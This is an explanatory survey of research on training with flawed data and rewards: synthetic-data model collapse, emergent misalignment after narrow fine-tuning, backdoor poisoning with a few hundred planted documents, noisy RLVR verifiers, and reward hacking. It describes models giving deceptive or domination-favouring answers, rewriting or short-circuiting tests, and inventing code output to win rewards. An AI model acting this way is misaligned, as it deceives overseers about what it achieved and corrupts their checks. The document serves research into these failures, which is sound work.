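Imperfect sampling is enough to destroy variety when each model learns from the previous one's output. Suppose adult heights have a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10 cm), and a model estimates their mean and variance from ten people. Those ten heights are closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the calculated variance is 90 on average. A second model learns from ten heights generated by the first, and its variance averages 81. The average falls to 12 after 20 rounds and 0.5 after 50, by which point the model generates almost the same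 height every time.

Statisticians correct this shrinkage by dividing by nine instead of ten. With that correction, the average variance over many chains of models stays at 100, but each single chain still eventually loses its variety because the random changes multiply. If the variance falls by half and then rises by half, it ends at 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the original. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) recommends judging collapse by single chains, since developers of large models cannot realistically average over many, and describes an experiment in which variety vanishes with probability one. Larger samples slow the process greatly. With 1,000 heights per round and no correction, the average variance would take nearly 700 rounds to halve.

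In this example, every round throws away the real heights. If five of the ten heights in each round came from new real people, the average variance would settle above 80. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, examines a related remedy, which is to keep the original data and add each new round of synthetic data to it. For a simple linear model whose data are replaced in every round, the test error after n rounds is

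n × σ²d/(T − d − 1)

where σ² measures the noise in the data, d is the number of weights and T is the number of examples per round. With σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111, each round adds 0.1, so the error reaches 2 after 20 rounds. When the data accumulate instead, the error soon levels off, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the whole.

Keeping the original data does not prevent all harm. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulating so much synthetic data can still produce a worse model than training on real data alone. *Context Collapse* describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which a synthetic share of only 0.1% can stop a model from improving with more data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether the error grows without limit, while the proof concerns whether it keeps falling, so an error that levels off above zero is consistent with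 both results.

Misunderstandings about model collapse are common because researchers define the term differently. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions, some of which conflict, and argues that public discussion has reduced a complex question to a simple threat.

Experiments closer to real pretraining show that the kind of synthetic text matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round of training on synthetic text, so its results don't show what would happen after many rounds. Mixing rephrased text with natural text did not make the models worse at foreseeable scales, but textbook-style synthetic text produced some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict.

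The source of synthetic text may matter more than its amount. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. In this theory, a model collapses if unstable data reach it, even through several other models. A model trained only on synthetic text can avoid collapse if that text comes from a model with stable sources.

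Developers who collect text from the web usually cannot trace it in this way. *SynthSentry* (2026) reviews studies of collapse in images, code and language and finds that none of them offers a procedure for judging an unlabelled collection of text. It also notes that language models can lose factual accuracy while staying fluent as they collapse, so text that reads well may still be a poor source of facts.

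### Bad advice that spreads to other topics

Training a model on wrong examples in one narrow field can change how it behaves in others. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave unsafe advice, behaved deceptively and argued that AI should dominate people, even on questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the user in the training examples gave a harmless reason for wanting insecure code, such as a computer security class. The models therefore seem to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

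In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) tested how much wrong data it takes to cause such damage. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, 10% to 90% of which were wrong. A language model then graded the fine-tuned models' answers to about 100 new questions from the same field and to questions from other areas of life.

The table covers the models trained on obviously wrong examples. A bad answer is one that the grader rated poor or dangerous.

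| Wrong examples | Bad code answers | Bad finance answers | Bad legal answers | Harmful answers outside finance | Harmful answers outside law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 41 | 9.5% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 90 | 22.5% | 29.7% |

Ouyang and colleagues found severe damage only when at least three quarters of the training examples were wrong. When 10% or 25% were wrong, bad answers were about as rare as in GPT-4o without fine-tuning, and the models gave no harmful answers outside the field they were fine-tuned on. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that performance and alignment can deteriorate tenfold or more once over 10% to 25% of the data are wrong.

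The quality of good answers did fall when only 10% of the examples were wrong. The grader rated 89 finance answers "excellent" before fine-tuning and 16 after it, and rated most of the others "good". But the researchers did not fine-tune any model on correct examples alone, so the correct examples may have caused this drop too.

Subtle errors spread further than obvious ones when they made up 90% of the examples. The share of harmful answers outside the field was then 38.9% for finance and 46.5% for law. Many of these answers seem to carry over the training pattern of confident bad advice. After training on obviously wrong finance examples, for instance, one model recommended pouring water on burning oil. (The published figures for health are identical to those for finance, probably because of a copying error.)

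The models trained on wrong code gave no harmful answers to the general questions, even when 90% of their examples were wrong. This differs from what Betley and colleagues found. A small amount of correct code may be enough to prevent such answers, but Ouyang and colleagues did not include a model trained only on wrong code, which would test this.

Later work supports the idea that narrow fine-tuning changes something that many topics share. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' activations before and after such training and found similar shifts for the training questions and for unrelated test questions. They also tried different learning schedules, looking for a model that fitted the training data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, but found no clear case. This suggests that training does not easily produce a model whose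 bad behaviour is confined to one topic, though they searched in only one narrow task.

The effect is broad but uneven. The original model's activations on a question helped predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be, so what a model learned before fine-tuning affects where the bad behaviour appears.

Researchers have also tried to repair misaligned models by steering them, which means changing a model's activations while it answers. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from Llama 3.3 70B from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers then pushed its activations in a direction associated with honesty, measured in the original model. Two versions of this method lowered the share to 24.2% and 20.8%.

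On a separate honesty test, the steered model scored 79.4% with one version and 74.6% with the other, well above the original model's 56.3%. Yet at least a fifth of its answers were still misaligned, so dishonesty cannot fully explain the misalignment. Steering worked with a direction taken from the original model, which suggests that fine-tuning left the model's internal representation of honesty largely intact. Steering does not change the weights, so the misaligned behaviour should return when the steering stops.

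### A small number of planted documents

The 100 wrong answers about Norway would be just as consistent in a data set of a million answers if no others mentioned Norway, because correct data about other countries would not contradict them. This may explain why someone who plants documents in a model's training data does not need more of them for a larger model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included documents meant to teach them to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and write normally otherwise. At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough, while 100 were not. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035%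 for the smallest.

Larger models are normally trained on more data. The extra clean text might have diluted the poisoned documents, but larger models can also learn from fewer examples, which might have hidden this. To check, Souly and colleagues trained their two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of data. The same number of poisoned documents had a similar effect at each amount.

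The finding is about how a model learns one hidden response, and general damage to a model may follow a different rule. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured how planted text affected predictions on clean text. Models' sensitivity to the planted text depended on both their size and how far training had progressed.

Gibberish is also a simple response to learn. Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the training data in two other cases, one where the model switched languages and one where fine-tuning taught it to comply with harmful requests. They leave open whether more complex behaviour would require more documents. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switching, faster in some runs than in others. They did not test whether behaviour planted in pretraining would survive the instruction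 and safety training that normally follows. Their largest model was also about thirty times smaller than the largest Llama 3 model, and whether the same number of documents would be enough at that scale is untested.

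## Wrong marks on tasks with checkable answers

Developers train language models on mathematics and programming partly because software can mark the answers, but the marks are often wrong. A verifier that compares text may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", and a short set of tests may pass a program that fails on other inputs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. In one study, a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of right answers to a set of mathematics problems and accepted no wrong ones. A language model marking answers to the same problems rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Researchers disagree about how much harm these errors do, largely because they have studied different kinds of error.

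### How GRPO uses the marks

The most common training method for RLVR is the one described earlier, which compares several attempts at the same question. It is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and it gives each attempt an advantage:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training pushes each attempt's probability up or down in proportion to its advantage. In the earlier example, where one attempt in four is right, the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes a stronger push, so a single success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of 3.87. If all the attempts get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

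### When noise slows learning and when it reverses it

Suppose the verifier makes random errors, so that its mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. A right answer then earns 1 − FNR on average, where FNR is the false negative rate, and a wrong answer earns the false positive rate, FPR. The difference is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A coin toss has a J of 0, because it accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects half of the right ones. If J is negative, wrong answers get more reward on average than right ones.

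If 25% of the attempts in a large group are right, and the verifier has an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10% (J = 0.7), the share of attempts rewarded is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375. The standard deviation of the rewards is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. A right answer's average reward is 0.9, so its expected advantage is (0.9 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about 1.08, compared with 1.73 with a perfect verifier. A wrong answer's expected advantage rises from −0.58 to −0.36, so training still favours right answers, but less strongly.

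Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens over many updates. If p is the share of wrong answers to a question, then in the simplest version of their model it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the marks. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero however noisy the marks are, so noise causes only a delay. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. The formula also shows that a model that never gets a question right (p = 1) cannot learn it at all, because there is no success to reinforce.

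They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion weights, on about 10,000 Python problems. They flipped the verifier's marks at random and averaged five runs for each setting. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems on its first attempt before training, and the following shares after 1,410 steps:

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
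| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results change direction where the theory predicts. The runs ended before noisy training could reach the same accuracy as clean training, so they do not show whether it eventually would, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

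At the same J, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The formula can explain this for a model that is usually wrong. Accepting 70% of its wrong answers makes the marks vary much more than rejecting 70% of its few right ones does, and GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the marks, so the advantage shrinks more. By the same reasoning, the verifier with only false positives should do better once the model is usually right, so the ranking in the table may not hold for stronger models.

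Noise can also lower the final accuracy if developers add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. A noisy verifier weakens the effect of the rewards relative to the penalty, so training settles at a lower accuracy, and more training with the same verifier does not close the gap. Rad and colleagues switched this penalty off. A study that Gupta and Joshi review used the penalty and a fixed amount of training, and random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points depending on the model. Part of that loss may have come from an unusual training setup.

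### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported that a model improved at mathematics even when its rewards had nothing to do with its answers. By the reasoning above, it should have learned nothing from them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and tested it on the 500 problems in MATH-500. Its accuracy started at 49.4% and rose by 29.1 points when they rewarded right answers. It rose by 21.4 points when they rewarded each attempt with a probability of one half, by 24.1 points when they rewarded answers that matched a wrong answer key, and by 13.8 points when they rewarded any answer inside the required box.

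Llama and OLMo models gained little from the random rewards or got worse. The Qwen models' gains were much smaller on AIME 2025, a competition held after the developers collected the models' training data. Training with any reward other than one for right answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues noticed that this model often writes Python code while reasoning, even though it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with any of the faulty rewards, about 90% or more of its answers contained code. The increase in code cannot explain the whole gain in accuracy. If nothing else had changed, a model that always wrote code would have scored 60.9%, but the model trained with random rewards scored about 70.8%.

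In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards could strengthen a habit that the model already has. GRPO uses clipping to limit how far a token's probability can move before the model makes new attempts. With a limit of 20%, training stops raising the probability of a token that starts at 0.1 once it passes 0.12, and stops lowering it once it falls below 0.08. For a token that starts at 0.9, the lower limit is 0.72, but the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore blocks some of the penalties on likely tokens but none of the rewards, so these tokens tend to become more likely.

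Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping makes a model more confident when the rewards are random, but found that confidence alone was not enough to improve its answers. Gupta and Joshi report that Chen et al. consider the clipping effect too small to teach the model anything, and that they also found gains in models outside the Qwen family.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found large gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not for Llama. Gupta and Joshi report that in this study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new set of problems that the model could not have memorized, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

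The starting score may also have been too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that putting questions in the standard chat format greatly lowered the accuracy of the untrained Qwen models, so part of the apparent improvement could be adjustment to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a claim of better reasoning should require the trained model to beat the untrained model when that model is given a better prompt, which requires no training.

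A more recent experiment suggests that the prompt matters even when the reward is random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. The outcome differed greatly depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens. The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the model produce some useful mathematical behaviour, which random updates sometimes reinforce. If so, random rewards can bring out a skill the model already has, but they provide no information about which answers are right.

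### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026) made the most direct challenge in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Shao and colleagues had built their wrong answer key from the model's own answers that were marked incorrect. Zhu and Kang checked a random sample of 20 and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the verifier had not recognized an equivalent form. They then rechecked the whole set with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and a second language model, and inspected samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the examples, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

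When Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems with wrong keys, it scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained with correct keys, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two sets of competition problems. Shao and colleagues had found a difference of only 5 points on MATH-500. Part of the original result still holds, because the model trained on wrong keys did better on its first attempt than the untrained model. Its accuracy was close to that of a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box.

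The harm was clearer when the models had several attempts at each problem. The model trained on wrong answer keys then scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model. Its reasoning was also shorter than that of the model trained on correct answer keys.

A plausible wrong key is harmful because it rewards a mistake the model already tends to make. Suppose 25% of the attempts at a question are right, 45% give the same popular wrong answer and 30% give other wrong answers. If the key contains the popular wrong answer, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts 60% of the wrong ones, so J is 1 − 0.6 − 1 = −0.6 for that question. Zhu and Kang found that the model earned 149% more reward on average with wrong keys than with correct ones, which fits this account. But each wrong key rewards a different mistake, whereas the habit of answering in the right format helps on every question.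 This may be why the model improved slightly on new problems even though its training rewarded wrong answers.

Random answer keys did even more harm. Zhu and Kang replaced the answers with random whole numbers, for example between 1 and 1,000, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. An attempt rarely matches such a key, so in most groups no attempt is rewarded and the model learns nothing. But if one attempt in a group of 16 happens to match, it has an advantage of 3.87, and training pushes the model strongly towards a number unrelated to the problem. Zhu and Kang did not test whether these accidental matches caused the drop in accuracy.

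They also studied errors that people had made in BIRD, a collection of questions about databases with a reference query for each. They checked 600 of its training examples by hand and found that 372 (62%) needed correction. They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion weights, on either the original or the corrected examples. Models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a separately corrected test.

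This is better evidence of what happens in practice than the wrong mathematics keys, because the errors were real and the models were large. But the training set was very small, and each model went through it ten times, so the same errors could influence it repeatedly. A larger set with fewer errors might do less harm.

### Flipped marks

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) kept the correct answer key but flipped the verifier's marks for a random 40% of questions, so right answers to those questions earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the marks were correct. Training failed when they flipped half of the marks, which is where J reaches zero. They trained the model with PPO, which is older than GRPO and uses a second network to predict the reward.

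The low starting score makes this tolerance look more impressive than it is. The same model started at about 42% on the same test in Shao and colleagues' experiments, which used a different prompt, so much of the rise in Lv and colleagues' experiment may have come from adapting to the prompt. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" without ever checking the answer, and the model reached 70.2%. Its accuracy later fell because its reasoning became so long that it ran out of space before answering.

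Other models tolerate less noise. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the marks for 30% of questions. J was still 0.4, so the simple theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) tested flipped marks with GRPO on short Python problems. Gupta and Joshi summarize the result as a loss of at most two points when up to 15% of groups had flipped marks. A revised version of the paper, with more runs, reports a loss of less than one point at up to 20% and about two points at 30%. These estimates are uncertain, with only 90 test problems and a 95% confidence interval at 20% that ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues warn that their results do not establish a safe level of noise.

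For a group in which every mark flips, each advantage keeps its size and changes sign. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 0.2, the average push is therefore 60% of its normal strength and still in the right direction.

Flipping marks for individual attempts did more harm than flipping them for whole groups. In two models with eight and nine billion weights, flipping 10% of individual marks lowered the best score by about 3.5 to 4 points, while flipping the marks for 10% of whole groups lowered it by less than one point. Most of these settings were run only once or twice. Lv and colleagues had expected individual flips to do less harm, because the other attempts at the question would still get correct marks.

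The difference may come from questions the model has already mastered. If all eight attempts in a group are right, flipping every mark still gives them equal rewards, so nothing changes. If only one mark flips, the mismarked answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get 0.38. Such errors cancel out on average, but they add random updates where there should be none. Plesner and colleagues also attribute the difference to how errors combine within a group when GRPO standardizes the rewards.

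### Results that seem to conflict

These experiments all involve bad marks, but the marks favour different answers:

| Fault | Reward for right answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random reward (Shao and colleagues) | As often as wrong ones | A gain of 21.4 points in one Qwen model; little gain or a loss in Llama and OLMo |
| Random answer key (Zhu and Kang) | Almost never | 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model |
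| Plausible wrong key (Zhu and Kang) | Never, while a common mistake is rewarded | 8.5 to 10 points below training on correct keys |
| Marks flipped for 40% of questions (Lv and colleagues) | For 60% of questions | 3.8 points below training on correct marks |
| Marks flipped for 20% of groups (Plesner and colleagues) | In 80% of groups | Less than 1 point below training on correct marks |

Zhu and Kang call the earlier claims of robustness invalid. They are right that training on a wrong answer key does serious harm, and that the supposedly wrong key used in earlier research contained many right answers. But they did not repeat the experiments with random rewards or flipped marks, so those results still hold for the models and tests involved.

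Whether an error repeats also matters. Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a question came up, so a question marked wrongly on one pass through the data could be marked correctly on the next. A wrong answer key gives the same wrong marks every time. Zhu and Kang argue that random flips are a poor model of ordinary RLVR because a rule-based verifier always gives the same answer the same mark. The same contrast between random and repeated errors appeared with wrong labels.

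### Verifier errors that follow a pattern

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied verifiers whose mistakes depend on the content of the answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both models solved about 20% of the sums at first and about 90% after training with a correct verifier. They then programmed the verifier to make particular mistakes and used a correct one to measure the models' true accuracy.

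Random errors mostly delayed learning. So did false negatives that followed a pattern, but these also taught the models unwanted habits. In one experiment, the verifier rejected every right answer written in a common mathematical format, and the models learned to avoid the format. In a more extreme experiment, it rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that made the language-detection program misclassify the text. Both then improved at arithmetic more slowly than usual, but their accuracy recovered.

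False negatives delay learning but don't prevent it, as long as the model can find some way to earn a reward. If the verifier rejects every answer in one subject, all attempts in that subject get the same mark and the model learns nothing from them.

False positives were more dangerous. In one experiment, the verifier accepted answers close to the correct one. With a tolerance of 10% and a correct sum of 79.637, for example, it would accept anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. By about step 50, it was accepting almost all wrong answers. Because nearly every attempt then earned a reward, the rewards differed too little for the model to learn much from them, and its accuracy levelled off below normal.

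In other experiments, reported by Gupta and Joshi, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy reached only 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. When it was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. Models trained with "Certainly" usually put the word at the start of an otherwise normal solution. Those trained with "python" wrote code that they could not run and then made up its output. In one example, the correct answer was 79.637 and the made-up output was −33.054.

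Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure they call conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that attempts containing the trigger would have with a correct verifier. In a group where 25% of attempts are right, a right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one has −0.58. The trigger's conditional advantage in that group is therefore 0.58 if half of the attempts containing it are right, and −0.58 if none are.

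They tested this with many three-token phrases as triggers. Phrases that were common at the start tended to cause collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually disappeared before they could do harm, but those with a positive one could spread along with right answers and also lead to a plateau.

J alone cannot explain the collapse. A verifier that accepts every right answer has a false negative rate of zero, so J cannot be negative and, at worst, the simple theory predicts no learning. But that theory assumes all wrong answers are equally likely to earn a reward. Suppose working through a sum gives the right answer 25% of the time, for an average reward of 0.25. Pretending to run Python earns a reward of 1 every time, even when the output is wrong. The model can use this approach for every sum,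 so training strengthens the approach on all of them.

A low initial error rate can also be misleading. Egashira and colleagues modified the verifier that accepted close answers so that the only close answers it accepted were overestimates, or only underestimates. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but final accuracy was worse, especially for OLMo. Aiming for the correct sum is still a safe way to earn a reward when the verifier allows errors on both sides, but when it allows them on only one side, the model may earn more reward by aiming too high or too low.

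The arithmetic task made these effects easy to measure, but the researchers chose the triggers, and real verifiers may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied the ordinary weaknesses of programming tests. The tests accepted some wrong programs but still favoured right ones on average, so J was positive. In three model families, wrong programs that passed the tests did not become more common during training. According to Gupta and Joshi, the weak tests inflated the reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on a separate test. The accepted bugs were concentrated in certain tasks, so an average could hide poor training on those tasks. If a model does find an easy way to get wrong answers accepted, the result is reward hacking.

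### Correcting for a noisy verifier

If the error rates are known, a program can adjust each mark. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) proposes what it calls a backward correction:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

With a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 10%, a reward of 1 becomes 1.14 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.29. On average, a right answer then receives 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29, or 1, and a wrong answer receives 0, the same as with a perfect verifier.

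The correction enlarges the errors along with the useful signal, because it does not identify which marks are wrong. If the FPR is 50% and the FNR is 40%, J is only 0.1, and the corrected rewards are 5 and −5. Correcting the rewards before GRPO standardizes them has no effect, because subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation removes the correction. Programs therefore apply the correction after standardization. Egashira and colleagues describe it as effectively a change in the learning rate.

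A second method, the forward correction, needs only the false negative rate. A program can estimate this rate by having a small language model recheck about 10% of rejected answers. In tests with random errors and a J of 0.7, both corrections brought average results close to those of clean training. Gupta and Joshi report smaller gains with real verifiers, between 1.2 and 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

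Both methods assume that the chance of a wrong mark depends only on whether the answer is right. A wrong answer key breaks this assumption. If half of the questions have wrong keys, the verifier may reject every right answer to those questions and none to the others. The false negative rate then averages 50%, but no single question has that rate. Correcting with the average strengthens what the model learns from the wrong keys as well as from the right ones.

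Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true error rates and tested it with half of the answer keys wrong. It did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO, and neither did four other variants of the training method. All of them scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training. On the database questions, models trained with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected examples. Gupta and Joshi conclude that rechecking the answers was the only remedy that worked for wrong keys.

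Rechecking some marks can also help. One reviewed system asks a small language model for a second opinion only when the rule-based verifier rejects an answer. This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. The second check can restore correct answers that the verifier wrongly rejected, but it may also accept wrong ones, and the system's developers did not report how often that happens. Where programming tests were weak, repairing the 18 worst test sets removed about half of the wrongly accepted programs.

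Egashira and colleagues used a correct verifier for some training steps and the faulty one for the rest. In the experiments where accuracy had reached a plateau, using the correct verifier at one step in ten was enough that accuracy improved late instead of stalling. With "python" as the trigger, training still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse required the correct verifier at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, so the models learned arithmetic only from the steps that used the correct verifier.

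## Rewards that pay for the wrong behaviour

Random marking errors mostly slow learning, but a model can learn to exploit a verifier that accepts every answer containing "python". More training then makes the harm worse, because each time the model is rewarded for cheating, it becomes more likely to cheat again.

Suppose a coding model honestly solves 30% of the tasks it attempts. In 1% of its attempts, it rewrites the tests instead, which solves nothing but always earns the full reward of 1. In a simplified form of training, each round multiplies the frequency of each strategy by its average reward, then rescales the frequencies so they add up to 100%.

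| Rounds of training | Attempts that cheat | Average reward | Tasks really solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.31 | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.37 | 27% |
| 4 | 55% | 0.69 | 13% |
| 6 | 93% | 0.95 | 2% |

Suppose instead that rewriting the tests no longer works, but the verifier accepts a random fifth of wrong programs. Honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.44 and attempts to cheat earn 0.2, so after six rounds the model tries to cheat in fewer than one attempt in 10,000. The example keeps the model's honest skill at 30%, whereas real training would normally improve it. But someone who saw only the average reward in the table would think training was going very well.

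### The corrupted reward channel

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) gave this problem a formal statement in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Each situation s has a true reward R(s), which the learner never sees. The learner sees only

observed reward = C_s(R(s))

where C_s is a function that may distort the reward differently in each situation. One of their examples is a boat-racing game in which a learner earned points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and so collected a high score without finishing the race.

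The distortion is fixed, so a learner that visits a faulty situation a thousand times sees the same wrong reward each time. Two worlds can have identical observed rewards but opposite true rewards. A learner cannot distinguish them, so it behaves the same way in both and does badly in at least one. Everitt and colleagues measured regret, which is how much less true reward a learner gets than the best possible behaviour would earn. They proved that if nothing limits the distortion, every learner's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

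Limiting the number of faulty situations is not enough to protect a learner that maximizes its observed reward. If a single faulty situation offers the highest observed reward, the learner will go there and stay.

One remedy is to let the learner get information about a situation from elsewhere. A robot whose sensor fails in the shower could learn from a person in the next room that standing in the shower is worth nothing. Another is to have the learner pick at random among situations that look good enough, instead of always choosing the one that looks best. Suppose ten situations appear to be worth at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, but one of them has a faulty reading and is really worth 0. A learner that maximizes may choose the faulty one every time, but one that picks at random among the ten gets a true reward of at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on average. This only works when good situations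 are plentiful, because the learner would always pick the faulty situation if it were the only one that appeared to be worth at least 0.9.

### Overoptimization

Language models trained on human preferences have a similar problem, because people cannot score millions of answers. Developers instead train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised too strongly for this predicted reward.

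"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (Gao et al., 2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller "proxy" reward models to imitate its preferences. It then optimized language models for the proxy's score and checked the results with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

One way to optimize is to generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. For this method, the gold score followed the curve

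gold score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the choice of answers has moved from the original model's (the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence), and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of about 22,000 moves d to 3 and lowers the gold score by a quarter. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with βd replaced by β log d.

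Proxies that were larger or trained on more comparisons allowed a higher gold score. A penalty for moving away from the original model did not allow a higher score and had much the same effect as stopping early. The gold model was itself a network, so the experiment measured agreement between two networks and could not reveal errors they shared.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model.

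Using several reward models helps with some errors. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) scored answers cautiously, for example by taking the lowest score from several reward models. This practically eliminated overoptimization when they chose the best of n answers. But *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that some reward hacking remained because all the reward models made similar mistakes. The other models can correct one that overrates long answers by chance, but they will all overrate long answers if the training data favour them.

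Penalizing a model for moving far from its starting point cannot make up for a reward model that occasionally gives a bad answer a huge score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed mathematically that if extreme overestimates of quality are common enough, a model can earn an enormous reward while staying close to its starting point and giving answers no better than before. If errors are independent of quality and extreme ones are rare enough, optimization still improves the answers.

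### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found that a model that learns reward hacking, in this case by cheating on programming tests, can go on to do much worse things. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they taught a pretrained model some ways to cheat, either by training it on artificial documents about them or by describing them in the prompt. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from the real training runs of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, choosing tasks on which they knew the cheats would work. One cheat ended the program before any test could fail, and the testing software counted this as a pass.

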